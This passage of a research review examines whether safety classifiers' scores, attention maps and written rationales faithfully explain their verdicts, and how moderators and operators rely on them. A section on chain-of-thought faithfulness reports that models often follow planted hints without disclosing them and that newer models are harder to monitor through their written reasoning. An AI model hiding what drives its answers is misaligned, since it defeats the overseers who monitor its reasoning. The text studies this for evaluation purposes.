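A strong result in such a test may mean that the guard relies heavily on a few alarming words, which could also cause more false alarms. Of the three large versions of LEG, the one trained on WildGuardMix lost the least F1 on every test set when Islam and Surdeanu masked three words. It also had the lowest false-alarm rate on XSTest, at 1.6%, compared with 11.2% for the version trained on ToxicChat and 22.0% for the one trained on Aegis2.0. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are consistent with that explanation.

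### Attention and saliency maps

Some tools colour words using numbers from inside the classifier instead of a separate highlighter. A developer could do this with LEG's attention weights. Before LEG classifies a prompt, it combines the words' lists of numbers into one summary, giving each word a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A weight of 0.4 on "overdose" does not necessarily mean that the word was 40% of the reason for the verdict.

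Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) tests whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. In many of the models tested, neither held consistently. Randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that some altered weights highlight irrelevant words without affecting the classification. A screening tool could therefore show two quite different heat maps for the same verdict, with no obvious reason to prefer either.

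This can happen because the weights apply to words that the encoder has already processed in context. By the time LEG weights the word "adult" in the nurse's question, the list of numbers representing that word may carry information about "overdose". Jain and Wallace found that attention behaved better in simple models that don't mix words this way.

The best-known reply is "Attention is not not Explanation". As *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) summarises it, the artificial weights did not perform as reliably as the learned ones. The existence of artificial weights therefore doesn't prove that the learned weights are useless as explanations. This is a fair objection to the title of Jain and Wallace's paper, but anyone who wants to use attention as an explanation still has to show that it works for their model.

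One way to test an attention-based explanation is to remove words in order of attention and count how many removals it takes to change the decision. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that Serrano and Smith tested attention this way in 2019. A better ranking changes the decision after fewer removals, so the method can compare rankings directly. The same test could compare LEG's and ARBITER's phrases with a random order or with SHAP.

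Training attention to match human-labelled words doesn't solve the problem. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) compares trained and untrained attention on news texts. People preferred the trained version in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained one in 18.0%, with the rest tied. But trained attention ranked the most influential word about 17th on average, which was worse than a random order. LEG's highlighter also learns from labels marking which words should matter, although it isn't an attention layer. Its high agreement with those labels therefore doesn't guarantee that it is faithful.

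Saliency maps instead use gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a word's internal representation changed slightly. Gradients are more directly tied to the output than attention weights are, but a slight change can have a very different effect from removing the word. If "overdose" or "toxic" alone would be enough to block the prompt, the score may hardly respond to a small change in either, and the map will then show both as unimportant.

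The size of a gradient also depends on the score. For a softmax over two words, the gradient of the score is the gradient of the logit gap multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the score. That factor is 0.065 at a score of 0.93 and 0.001 at 0.999, so a word with the same effect on the logits looks 65 times less important at the higher score. Using the gradient of the logit gap removes this distortion. It doesn't help with words that can substitute for each other, which an operator can find only by removing them together.

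## Written rationales from guards that reason before deciding

The last explanation in the nurse's log entry is the rationale that her request could enable self-harm. If a reasoning guard produced the entry, it wrote the rationale before the verdict, so the rationale could have influenced the verdict, unlike a category code that comes afterwards. But guards usually learn to write rationales by imitating a larger model, which was often given the correct verdict before writing.

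### How guards learn to write rationales

Most safety datasets contain verdicts but no reasons, so developers ask a larger model, the teacher, to write the reasons. For GuardReasoner, Liu, Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4o each prompt, the chatbot's response and the correct labels, then told it to write the reasoning steps leading to those labels and keep them consistent with the conclusion. The resulting training text therefore justifies verdicts that GPT-4o was given and did not have to work out.

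If an annotator had labelled the nurse's question "unsafe", GPT-4o would have had to justify that label, and might well have written something like the rationale in the log. Given the label "safe", it would have written about clinical need instead. Both rationales would read well, and the guard would learn from whichever one it received.

Training then has two stages. In the first, the guard learns to write the rationale R and then the verdict Y when it sees the input X. The penalty has two parts:

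−ln P(R, Y | X) = −ln P(R | X) − ln P(Y | X, R)

The first part of the training loss trains the guard to write what GPT-4o wrote. The second trains it to give the correct verdict after text that already supports that verdict, so the guard can reduce this part of the loss by repeating the text's conclusion.

In the second stage, the guard answers each training input several times, and the developers keep the inputs on which it gave both right and wrong verdicts. Further training makes outputs with right verdicts more likely and outputs with wrong verdicts less likely, with extra weight on inputs that the guard often got wrong. Only the verdict determines which outputs count as good, so an output whose rationale invents a motive for the user still counts as good if its verdict is correct.

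Neither stage checks whether the rationale describes the guard's own process. GPT-4o couldn't have described that process, because it was given only the text and the labels. If the guard learns to react to the word "overdose" or to the writing style of adversarial prompts, few if any of the rationales it was trained on will describe that reaction.

Many other guards learn in a similar way. In *OmniGuard*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) built a guard for text, images, video and audio using teacher models that received the label and the violated categories before writing a critique. They call the critique an intermediate representation of the guard's decision process, but it comes last in the output, after the verdict and the categories.

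*ThinkGuard* also puts its critique after the verdict, so the critique can't influence the verdict it accompanies. Training on critiques still raised average F1 on four benchmarks to 74.8%, compared with 72.3% for the same base model trained only on labels. Learning to write reasons may therefore improve a guard's verdicts even when the written reasons play no part in them. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) rely on this idea in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*. Their guard learns from written rationales early in training, then replaces them with internal steps and writes no rationale when it screens a prompt.

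Islam and colleagues object that showing the teacher the label encourages reasoning in support of a predetermined decision. They trained their guard, ARBITER, on texts that its base model wrote from the prompt alone. These texts contain a case for "safe", a case for "unsafe" and a comparison of the two. Each training example then ends with the correct label as its verdict, even if the comparison favoured the other side. An extra penalty pulls the guard's internal representation of the comparison towards the correct side. Writing the texts without the label avoids forced justifications, but some training examples may end in a verdict that contradicts the text before it.

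### The same model with and without reasoning

Na, who developed LeanGuard, tested whether the reasoning improves the verdicts. Na trained two versions of the same 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's data, with the same optimiser and training schedule. One version learned to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other learned to write only the verdict. Na repeated each training run three times and averaged F1 over three tasks: judging prompts, judging responses and recognising refusals.

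The version with reasoning scored 81.35% and the version without it scored 81.42%. The standard deviation between runs was up to 0.4 points, so the difference is negligible. GuardReasoner's developers had made a similar comparison and found a large benefit:

| Training of the 1B model | F1 in GuardReasoner's paper | F1 in LeanGuard's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 74.71% | 81.42% |
| Reasoning, then verdict | 81.01% | 81.35% |

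The papers report similar figures for the version with reasoning but different ones for the version without it, where Na's figure looks more reliable. In Liu, Gao and colleagues' results, an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on verdicts scored 67.5%, worse than the 1B model. The same 8B model had scored 78.9% when trained on one of the four datasets. Adding the other three cut its score for recognising refusals from 88% to 57%. More data shouldn't lower a score that much, so there was probably a problem with how they trained or scored this baseline. Most of the reported 6.3-point gain at 1B may therefore come from a weak baseline.

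Reasoning may still help in other settings. Na extends the conclusion to 3-billion-parameter models, but at that size compares GuardReasoner only with a small encoder, which differs from it in much more than reasoning. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning improved overall accuracy in an 8B model trained on the same data. Reasoning can also help general models not trained as guards. In Liu, Gao and colleagues' tests on prompts, asking GPT-4o to reason first raised its F1 from 70% to 78%, although GPT-4 barely improved.

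Na also trained T5, a model with a different architecture, and found that reasoning lowered its F1 from 80.0% to 73.0%. Na gives this result little weight because this type of model can build on errors in its own earlier text.

The benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve results, as Na acknowledges. Most require only one judgement about a short text. Reasoning might matter more under a hospital policy that allows dosing questions from clinical staff but requires a referral, rather than a block, when the person asking seems to be the patient.

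### Whether the guard decides before it writes

Na also makes the stronger claim that the guard has effectively decided before it writes anything, and that its reasoning only justifies the decision. The theoretical part of the argument is that the guard generates its reasoning from the input, so the reasoning can't contain information about the correct label that the input lacks. Na accepts that this is true almost by definition and that reasoning could still make the answer easier to compute, in the way that long multiplication helps people find a product without adding information. The claim therefore depends on two measurements.

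Na first had the guard regenerate its reasoning several times for each input and took the majority verdict. This changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs.

We'd expect that if the guard decides first, but also if it reasons reliably. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper in ten different ways should get 408 every time, even though the answer depends on the working. A majority vote also hides some variation, since an input on which 60% of runs end in "unsafe" can easily count as stable.

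Na argues that reasoning rarely overturns a guard's first impression, defined as the verdict it would give from the input alone. Resampling doesn't measure how often that happens either, because every verdict in the experiment came after some reasoning. Testing the claim would require verdicts from the same guard without reasoning.

Changing even 5% of verdicts could be important. If the first impression is wrong on 150 of 1,000 inputs and reasoning changes 50 verdicts, all from wrong to right, errors fall by a third. Na's calculation rules this out only by assuming that wrong first impressions are no more likely to change than right ones. The nearly equal F1 scores are better evidence against a benefit of this size, at least for the 1B model.

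The second measurement used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal state. Na trained the probe on the guard's state just before the verdict and applied it to earlier states. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end. Na concludes that the guard's verdict was already fixed before it wrote the reasoning.

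A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. The guard's internal state could encode from the start that a prompt concerns overdoses, even if the verdict still depended on what the guard wrote next. The figure of 0.67 is also a reason for doubt, because reasoning guards tend to give their verdict words probabilities near 0 or 1, and a probe that read the decision at the last moment should probably be more confident. The probe may have detected something more general, such as a sensitive topic, which wouldn't change during the reasoning. An average can also stay flat while confidence rises on some inputs and falls on others.

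The harmless prompt whose risk score rose sharply in Chegini and colleagues' tests is also a counterexample, because the reasoning seems to have changed the verdict for the worse.

I think Na's experiments are good evidence that a small guard doesn't need written reasoning on current benchmarks, but much weaker evidence that a guard ignores the reasoning it does write.

Reasoning that determines the verdict can still be unfaithful. Suppose the word "overdose" makes the guard begin with "This request seeks self-harm information", and the rest of the text and the verdict follow from that sentence. Replacing the sentence would change the verdict, so the reasoning does affect the outcome, but the text leaves out the fact that a single word led the guard to write that sentence.

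### Rationales that contradict the verdict

Some unfaithful rationales are visible in the log because they don't match the verdict. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms in *ConsisGuard*: under-enforcement, where the rationale identifies harm but the verdict is "safe", and over-enforcement, where the rationale supports a harmless interpretation but the verdict is "unsafe". The nurse's entry would have been over-enforcement if its rationale had described a routine clinical question and the screen had blocked her anyway.

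The paper uses a language model as a judge to score rationales on two criteria. Policy grounding is how correctly the rationale applies the written policy to the input, and decision entailment is how well the verdict follows from the rationale. The paper reports only the weighted average of the two scores, on a ten-point scale. The table gives this average and F1 for a guard with 7 billion parameters.

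| Version | Consistency, prompts | Consistency, responses | F1, prompts | F1, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.02 | 8.42 | 69.9% | 68.1% |
| Trained on selected rationales | 9.11 | 9.09 | 81.1% | 80.8% |
| ConsisGuard | 9.39 | 9.41 | 81.6% | 81.7% |

Wang, Chu and colleagues also measured how often each kind of contradiction occurred. Their chart shows both kinds in a guard with ordinary training and fewer of each in ConsisGuard, but they don't state the rates. The average scores can't replace those rates. A guard that scored 9 on nine verdicts and 1 on the tenth would average a respectable 8.2, even though one verdict in ten contradicted its rationale.

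Small differences in these scores mean little. The same base model, with the same F1, scores 8.02 on prompts in one of the paper's tables and 8.39 in another, a larger gap than the one between ConsisGuard and the version in the row above it. The paper warns that the scores may inherit the judge's biases.

The judge's instructions also mix consistency with accuracy. They require deducting points if a rationale overlooks context and so leads to a misjudgement, for example by treating sensitive words in educational material as harmful. Such a rationale can still agree perfectly with its verdict. The same two criteria were used to select the rationales for ConsisGuard's training, so the guard learned from text that this kind of judge rates highly. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, again had access to the correct verdict. Another training method scored even higher on consistency, 9.65 on prompts and 9.71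 on responses, with slightly lower F1 than ConsisGuard.

Even a perfect consistency score wouldn't show that the rationale caused the verdict, because both could have the same cause. In the nurse example, the rationale and verdict agree completely, but the word "overdose" could have led the guard both to write about self-harm and to answer "unsafe".

A contradiction between the rationale and the verdict is more informative than agreement. If a rationale supports allowing the request but the verdict is "unsafe", the guard didn't follow its rationale. The hospital could therefore use a consistency check to find some unfaithful rationales, but the check couldn't show that the others are faithful.

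Wang, Chu and colleagues also tried to connect the rationale and verdict inside ConsisGuard during training. They identified the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that most influenced the rationale and those that most influenced the verdict. The two groups were partly distinct, which may help explain how a guard's verdict can contradict its rationale. They then trained the model to keep the average activity of both groups close to the values in highly consistent examples. This improved the scores, but similar average activity doesn't show that the verdict on a particular prompt depended on its rationale.

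### Correct verdicts with false reasons

A rationale can agree with a correct verdict and still be false. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (November 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues examined guards that judge memes, where a false description of the image is easy to identify. They split each rationale into small factual claims, such as "a man is holding a sign", and had a model check each claim against the image.

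The table shows results for one 32-billion-parameter model. "Direct" means the model reasoned from the whole image, while DeepEyes is a method that can inspect parts of the image before answering.

| Dataset | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, DeepEyes | Supported claims, direct | Supported claims, DeepEyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-C | 60.5% | 75.4% | 69.1% | 66.0% |
| Harm-P | 60.3% | 64.2% | 74.5% | 68.3% |
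| MAMI | 69.3% | 82.8% | 80.6% | 74.1% |
| PrideMM | 62.5% | 72.0% | 73.8% | 70.9% |

DeepEyes gave more accurate verdicts on every dataset, but its rationales contained more false claims. This trade-off was unusually clear. A few other methods improved both the verdicts and the rationales on some datasets, but none did so consistently. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem either, since with direct reasoning a 7B model made slightly more supported claims than the 32B model on all four datasets.

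An operator who chose the more accurate guard could therefore get worse explanations without noticing. Errors were most common in claims about attributes and relationships (such as who is doing what to whom), which often determine whether a meme is hateful.

Even rationales with accurate descriptions sometimes gave the wrong reason for a correct verdict, for example by naming the wrong target of an insult. Wang, Zhao and colleagues call this mis-attribution and describe it as substantial on several datasets. Their overall attribution score also counts false alarms and misses, so it doesn't show how often a correct verdict came with a wrong reason.

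They reduced the false claims by rewarding the 7B model during training when image tools made its rationale more accurate than one written without tools. The share of supported claims rose to between 94.5% and 97.8%, and accuracy was similar to the strongest alternative's. Part of the improvement may be superficial, because training rewarded the same kind of score that the test measured. The rationales also became more concise, and a guard can raise its score by making fewer risky claims. The attribution score improved by only 0.2 to 10 points, depending on the dataset.

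These tests measure whether a rationale describes the input accurately, not whether it is faithful to the guard's actual reason for its decision. If a guard flags an image because it mistakes a phone for a gun, a rationale that says it flagged a gun is faithful but wrong about the image. Correcting the description afterwards would make it match the image but misstate why the guard flagged it.

When the prompt is text, a moderator can check such claims by reading it. The first sentence of the guard's rationale is accurate, since the nurse did ask how much of a medicine counts as an overdose. The second, that the answer could enable self-harm, is a judgement about risk, which the moderator can't check just by reading her prompt.

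### Rationales reconstructed on request

Guards use more compute and time when they write out their reasoning. In Liu, Gao and colleagues' tests, an 8B guard wrote about 260 tokens per input with reasoning and 17 without, and reasoning more than doubled the time it took. Few people will read the reasoning, because most verdicts never lead to an appeal.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, October 2026) presents LR-GUARD, a guard that writes out its reasoning only when someone asks. LR-GUARD learns from ARBITER but replaces ARBITER's three texts with 32 extra positions after the prompt: 8 for the case for "safe", 8 for the case for "unsafe" and 16 for the comparison. It fills these positions with numbers instead of words in a single pass, then gives its verdict. A separate component can later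 produce the three texts.

LR-GUARD was about as accurate as ARBITER (88.9% F1 on WildGuardMix, compared with 89.1%) and 19 times faster when screening one prompt at a time. This supports Na's view that a guard doesn't need to write its reasoning to reach good verdicts.

The reconstructed text can't have influenced the verdict, because it is produced afterwards and the guard never receives it as input. It could still be faithful if it accurately described the internal states that did influence the verdict. Islam and colleagues show that these states matter by replacing them with states from another prompt. The guard's confidence in the correct verdict generally fell when the other prompt had the opposite label, and rose on average when it had the same label. Changing the states and observing the effect gives stronger evidence of influence than a probe does.

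The evidence that the text describes those states is much weaker. The main measure is the text's semantic similarity to ARBITER's text for the same prompt, which averages between 0.83 and 0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1. But ARBITER is a different guard, and its own text may not be faithful. Two texts about the same prompt in the same format should be fairly similar anyway, and the paper gives no baseline. The component that writes the text also receives the prompt, so it could imitate ARBITER well while ignoring the 32 positions. Islam and colleagues don't report whether the text changes when they replace the states.

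One annotator also compared 100 reconstructions with ARBITER's originals. All three parts kept their meaning in 72 cases. The reconstructed comparison agreed with LR-GUARD's verdict in 85 cases, so in the other 15, a moderator would have received an explanation that didn't match the verdict. With only 100 examples, the true mismatch rate could be from about 9% to 23%.

ARBITER writes its comparisons before its verdicts, but they matched the verdicts about as often as reasoning reconstructed afterwards did. The results showed no sign that reasoning written first matches the verdict better, though the samples were small and the annotators were different.

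### Faithfulness in general-purpose models

Researchers have tested faithfulness more directly in general models by introducing a known influence on the answer and checking whether it appears in the model's written reasoning. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) is an early example that added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The models often followed the bias, but it didn't appear in their written reasoning.

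In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger version of this test on 12 open reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in a 2025 experiment with the same kinds of hint.

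The rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rates differed much more between models, so some models probably disclose more than others. Model family and training method predicted disclosure better than size did.

Young also ran a keyword search, which found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Keyword searches are crude, but the gap is large. A screening product that stores a short rationale and discards the longer reasoning may lose the part that mentions what influenced the decision.

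Whether a model discloses an influence on its answer can also depend on the kind of influence. In a study of logic puzzles that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A reader who saw it acknowledge harmful hints could easily assume that it would acknowledge helpful ones too.

The percentages from these experiments shouldn't be applied to guards, because the experiments used exam questions and puzzles, not moderation, and an influence such as a planted hint is easier to describe than a learned reaction to a word. But there is little reason to expect rationales from guards trained on teacher-written justifications to include such influences more often, since those justifications rarely cover anything except the content of the input and the policy.

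Newer models may reveal less of their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning. OpenAI also said the model can complete many more tasks without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, but described its reasoning as legible and informative.

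Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring works only under several conditions, including that the model needs written reasoning for complex tasks and that the text reflects the computation. The first condition makes the second more likely, because a model that can't solve a problem without writing out the steps has to put some of its real working into the text. Judging a short prompt doesn't seem to require written steps. A guard can reach the same verdict without writing anything, so its text can leave out the real working without making the verdict less accurate.

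### What an unfaithful rationale is good for

An unfaithful rationale can still be useful if its reader treats it as an argument about the prompt rather than a record of the guard's process. Na argues this even though he concludes that the reasoning doesn't change verdicts. To save a lot of compute, Na suggests running a guard without reasoning and generating a rationale only when someone requests an audit. However, a rationale from a second model would be that model's view of the prompt, and should be labeled as such in the log.

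Rationales can help an operator audit a policy. Suppose the hospital reads 50 rationales for blocked dosing questions, and all of them cite the self-harm policy but none mentions that the user might be a clinician. The policy may lack an exception for clinical work. The hospital can add one and run the 50 prompts again, which takes little work. If the guard still blocks them, the missing exception wasn't the whole cause. This test works only if the guard takes the hospital's policy as input.

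Rationales may also help people find mistakes in labels. Liu, Gao and colleagues asked three annotators to relabel the inputs where GuardReasoner disagreed with the original label, showing them the guard's verdict and explanation. With the corrected labels, GuardReasoner 8B's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1% to 89.9%, while Llama Guard 3's rose from 68.5% to 69.4%.

This is weaker evidence for the explanations than it looks. The annotators reviewed only cases that had been counted as GuardReasoner's errors, so any correction would favour it. No comparison group relabelled the same inputs without the explanations. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped annotators spot those mistakes and how much they just persuaded annotators to agree with GuardReasoner.

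In an appeal, the rationale gives the nurse something specific to answer. If she sees only a score of 0.93, all she can do is insist that it's wrong. With the rationale, she can explain that she is treating a patient and needs to know when to take blood levels. The moderator can then decide whether the policy allows her question, and that decision can be right even if the rationale misdescribes what the guard did. But allowing her question doesn't change the guard, which may block the next nurse for the same reason.

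## How operators, moderators and blocked users read scores and reasons

Three people might read the nurse's log entry: the operator who set the threshold at 0.80, the moderator who reviews the block, and the nurse herself, if the hospital shows her any of it. Each could draw a different wrong conclusion. The experiments below tested how social-media moderators, security analysts and people answering questions with an AI's help read similar outputs, but none used the output of a prompt-screening system.

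### The operator who sets a threshold

If the guard was calibrated on balanced data, a prompt that scores 0.93 at the hospital has only about a 12% chance of being harmful, so about 88 in 100 blocks at this score are wrong. The operator's most likely mistake is to read the score as a 93% chance. They would then expect only 7 in 100 of these blocks to be wrong, and might leave the threshold alone or even suspend accounts automatically.

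Operators can also switch between interpretations without noticing. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, the developer whose image scored 0.35 for violence asks whether to allow flagged images that score below 50%. In the same post, the developer asks whether a score of 50% for sexual content means pornography or a woman in a short skirt. The developer treats the score as a probability in the first question and as a measure of severity in the second.

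When misses do serious harm, acting only on high scores is riskier than acting on lower ones too. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) simulated analysts in a security operations center (SOC), the team that handles an organisation's security alerts. One analyst escalates an alert only if its raw score is at least 0.7, while another uses calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.09, set by weighing the harm of missed attacks against that of false alarms. The first analyst missed more attacks than one who used a threshold of 0.5.

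This result was inevitable, because raising a threshold can't catch more attacks. No people took part, so the simulation illustrates the harm the habit can do but not how many analysts have it. Chowdhury and Tanvir also add a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts, those with a calibrated probability between 0.45 and 0.55. At a threshold of 0.09, the rule never changes a decision because the analyst would already escalate those alerts.

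People can learn to correct misleading scores if they quickly find out which verdicts were right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge 50 times whether an AI's answer was correct, based only on its stated confidence. Participants who saw an overconfident AI were right 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. The share of its wrong answers that they accepted fell from 62% at first to 19% by the end. Their final accuracy was about the same as that of people who saw an AI without this bias.

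Participants found it much harder to adapt to a reversed scale. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants largely failed to adapt. This is a reason to be careful with scales like Cloudflare's, where low scores mean danger, although operators can read the documentation, while the participants had to discover the reversal themselves.

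Li and Steyvers told participants after every trial whether they had judged correctly, but operators rarely get feedback this good. The hospital learns of a false alarm only if someone complains, and it may never learn of a miss. An operator who has learned to discount the guard's scores still has to change the threshold, because the software will keep blocking at 0.80.

Operators can also decide where to trust a model instead of applying one threshold everywhere. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had 240 crowdworkers look through a toxicity model's predictions and choose keywords for which it seemed reliable. The system then acted on the model's flags only in comments containing those keywords. This combination had higher precision than the model alone, but it beat keyword rules alone only when the model was trained on data from the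 same community as the comments.

The hospital could use the same idea in reverse and send dosing questions flagged for self-harm to a person instead of blocking them. It would need to review many such flags first, since the nurse's entry alone doesn't show whether the guard is generally unreliable on dosing questions. Keywords may also work less well for prompts than for comments, because a word like "overdose" appears in both clinical questions and dangerous ones.

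### Whether confidence scores help people rely on a system

A moderator could use a score to decide which flags to check most carefully. This works only if the score separates right verdicts from wrong ones and the moderator acts on the difference. Experiments on whether people act on such differences have had mixed results.

Some studies found a benefit from showing people a model's confidence. In a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, it helped people match their trust to the model's reliability. But it wasn't enough to improve the decisions that people and the model made together, partly because people need knowledge the model lacks in order to correct it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites another 2020 study, by Tschandl and colleagues, in which doctors made more accurate diagnoses when the AI's help included confidence than when it didn't.

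*AI, Take the Wheel* examined when people answering questions switched to an AI's answer, and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict switching. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether recalibrating a model changes how people trust and use its forecasts. In the study, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and 175 saw forecasts of whether borrowers would repay loans. Recalibration cut the ECE from 8.9% to 0.8% for rain and from 6.4% to 0.6% for loans, but it did not change how much people said they trusted the model or how closely their decisions followed its forecasts. The result is less surprising given that the correction moved the typical forecast by only a few percentage points and each person saw 20 cases. Recalibrating a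 guard with an ECE of 30% might give a different result.

When Nizri and colleagues exaggerated the forecasts they showed people, people's decisions correlated better with the model's predictions. Their method assumes that people treat very high probabilities as lower than they are, and very low ones as higher, so it moves the displayed number closer to 0% or 100%. For example, their formula displays a calibrated probability of 78% as 93%. The improved correlation shows that people followed the model more closely, not that they were right more often. The adjusted number is also no longer calibrated, so it would mislead an operator who used it to set a threshold.

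A system's confidence can also affect how sure people are of themselves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but explaining the AI's verdict or its uncertainty had no effect on their confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's and could stay there after the AI was removed. Telling people immediately whether they were right reduced the effect.

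If this carries over to moderation, an overconfident guard could make the hospital's moderators overconfident too. A second moderator would then be a weaker check on the first if both had seen the score of 0.93. The hospital could ask moderators to judge the prompt before they see the score. People are more likely to keep a first judgement when they are sure of it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% of the time when they were most confident. Only 27 people took part, and the task was solving puzzles.

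### The reviewer who checks a flag

The rationale is most likely to mislead the moderator, who may uphold the block believing that the guard has already taken the nurse's purpose into account. A good review would start with the prompt and the hospital's rules for clinical staff.

An early experiment shows that an explanation's effect on moderators depends heavily on whether it is right. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 crowdworkers to moderate 30 social-media posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic and ten were harmless but looked toxic. Participants saw an explanation written by GPT-3.5, an explanation written by the researchers, only the group that the post targeted, or no added information.

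| Posts | GPT-3.5 explanations that were right | Reviewers' accuracy with them | Accuracy with human-written explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, toxic | 60% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Hard, harmless | 90% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

On the hard toxic posts, reviewers who read GPT-3.5's explanations were 7.7 percentage points less accurate than those who read human-written explanations, which were always correct. GPT-3.5 described one subtly toxic post as harmless. Only 40% of the reviewers who read that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55% of those who saw no explanation.

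It's less clear whether GPT-3.5's explanations were better than no explanation. Zhang and colleagues report that on hard toxic posts they improved accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 7.2 points for human-written ones. Subtracting these gains from the accuracies in the table gives two different baselines for accuracy without explanations, 54.0% and 56.9%. If the higher baseline is right, GPT-3.5's explanations had no effect on accuracy or slightly lowered it. The evidence that correct explanations help is much stronger.

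Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested persuasion more directly in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*. They told GPT-3 to explain why a tweet was hateful, and separately why the same tweet was not, much as GuardReasoner's developers gave GPT-4o a label to justify. In total, 2,400 people rated 100 tweets for hatefulness from 1 to 5. The explanations shifted average ratings of non-hateful tweets toward the verdict GPT-3 was told to defend. These tweets averaged 3.16 without an explanation, 3.64 with an argument that they were hateful and 2.73 with an argument that they weren't.

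Wang, Hee and colleagues also report that the explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. This figure is weaker evidence than the shift in ratings. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority of three raters who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three other raters who didn't. Some of those majorities would have differed by chance, and the researchers didn't repeat the round without explanations to find out how many.

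Later experiments outside moderation found similar effects. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation also made them less likely to accept wrong answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of people judging tutors' feedback, found that written reasoning increased over-reliance but highlighted text did not. The hospital's evidence phrases may therefore be less risky for its moderators than the rationale, though they could still draw attention to the wrong word.

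### Showing the case for each verdict

Moderators seem harder to mislead when they see arguments on both sides. When Wang, Hee and colleagues showed raters both GPT-3 explanations, the average ratings hardly differed from those given without any explanation. Longer, step-by-step arguments led to fewer misclassifications than short ones, but a pair of them averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 raters didn't scroll down to read both in full.

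Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the idea in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. They asked 450 people to report illegal social-media posts and choose the German legal provision that each post violated. One group saw a single AI-suggested provision with a rationale, another saw AI arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no AI help. Each person in the two AI groups handled one post where the AI was right and one where it was wrong.

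| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point difference when the AI was wrong is large, and it arose even though the AI's arguments favoured the wrong provision. The 4.7-point difference when the AI was right could be due to chance. If both differences are real, a single suggestion gives better results only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. In the hospital's table of 10,000 prompts, only 31% of flags were right, so on these numbers its moderators would do much better with arguments for both sides.

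The comparison is rough because choosing among legal provisions differs from deciding whether to uphold a block. Choosing the right provision didn't lead people to milder action. When the AI suggested an overly broad provision, 92% of those who saw arguments on both sides chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion. This difference could be due to chance.

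ARBITER already produces the necessary text, since it generates arguments for both verdicts before choosing one. Logging both arguments would let the moderator see the clinical reading of the nurse's question, if the guard had included it.

### Speed, trust and accuracy

Explanations can make reviewers faster without making them more accurate. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) studied 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 800 posts without explanations, 800 with a general description of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with "structured" explanations, which highlighted phrases and labelled their roles, such as the target of an insult.

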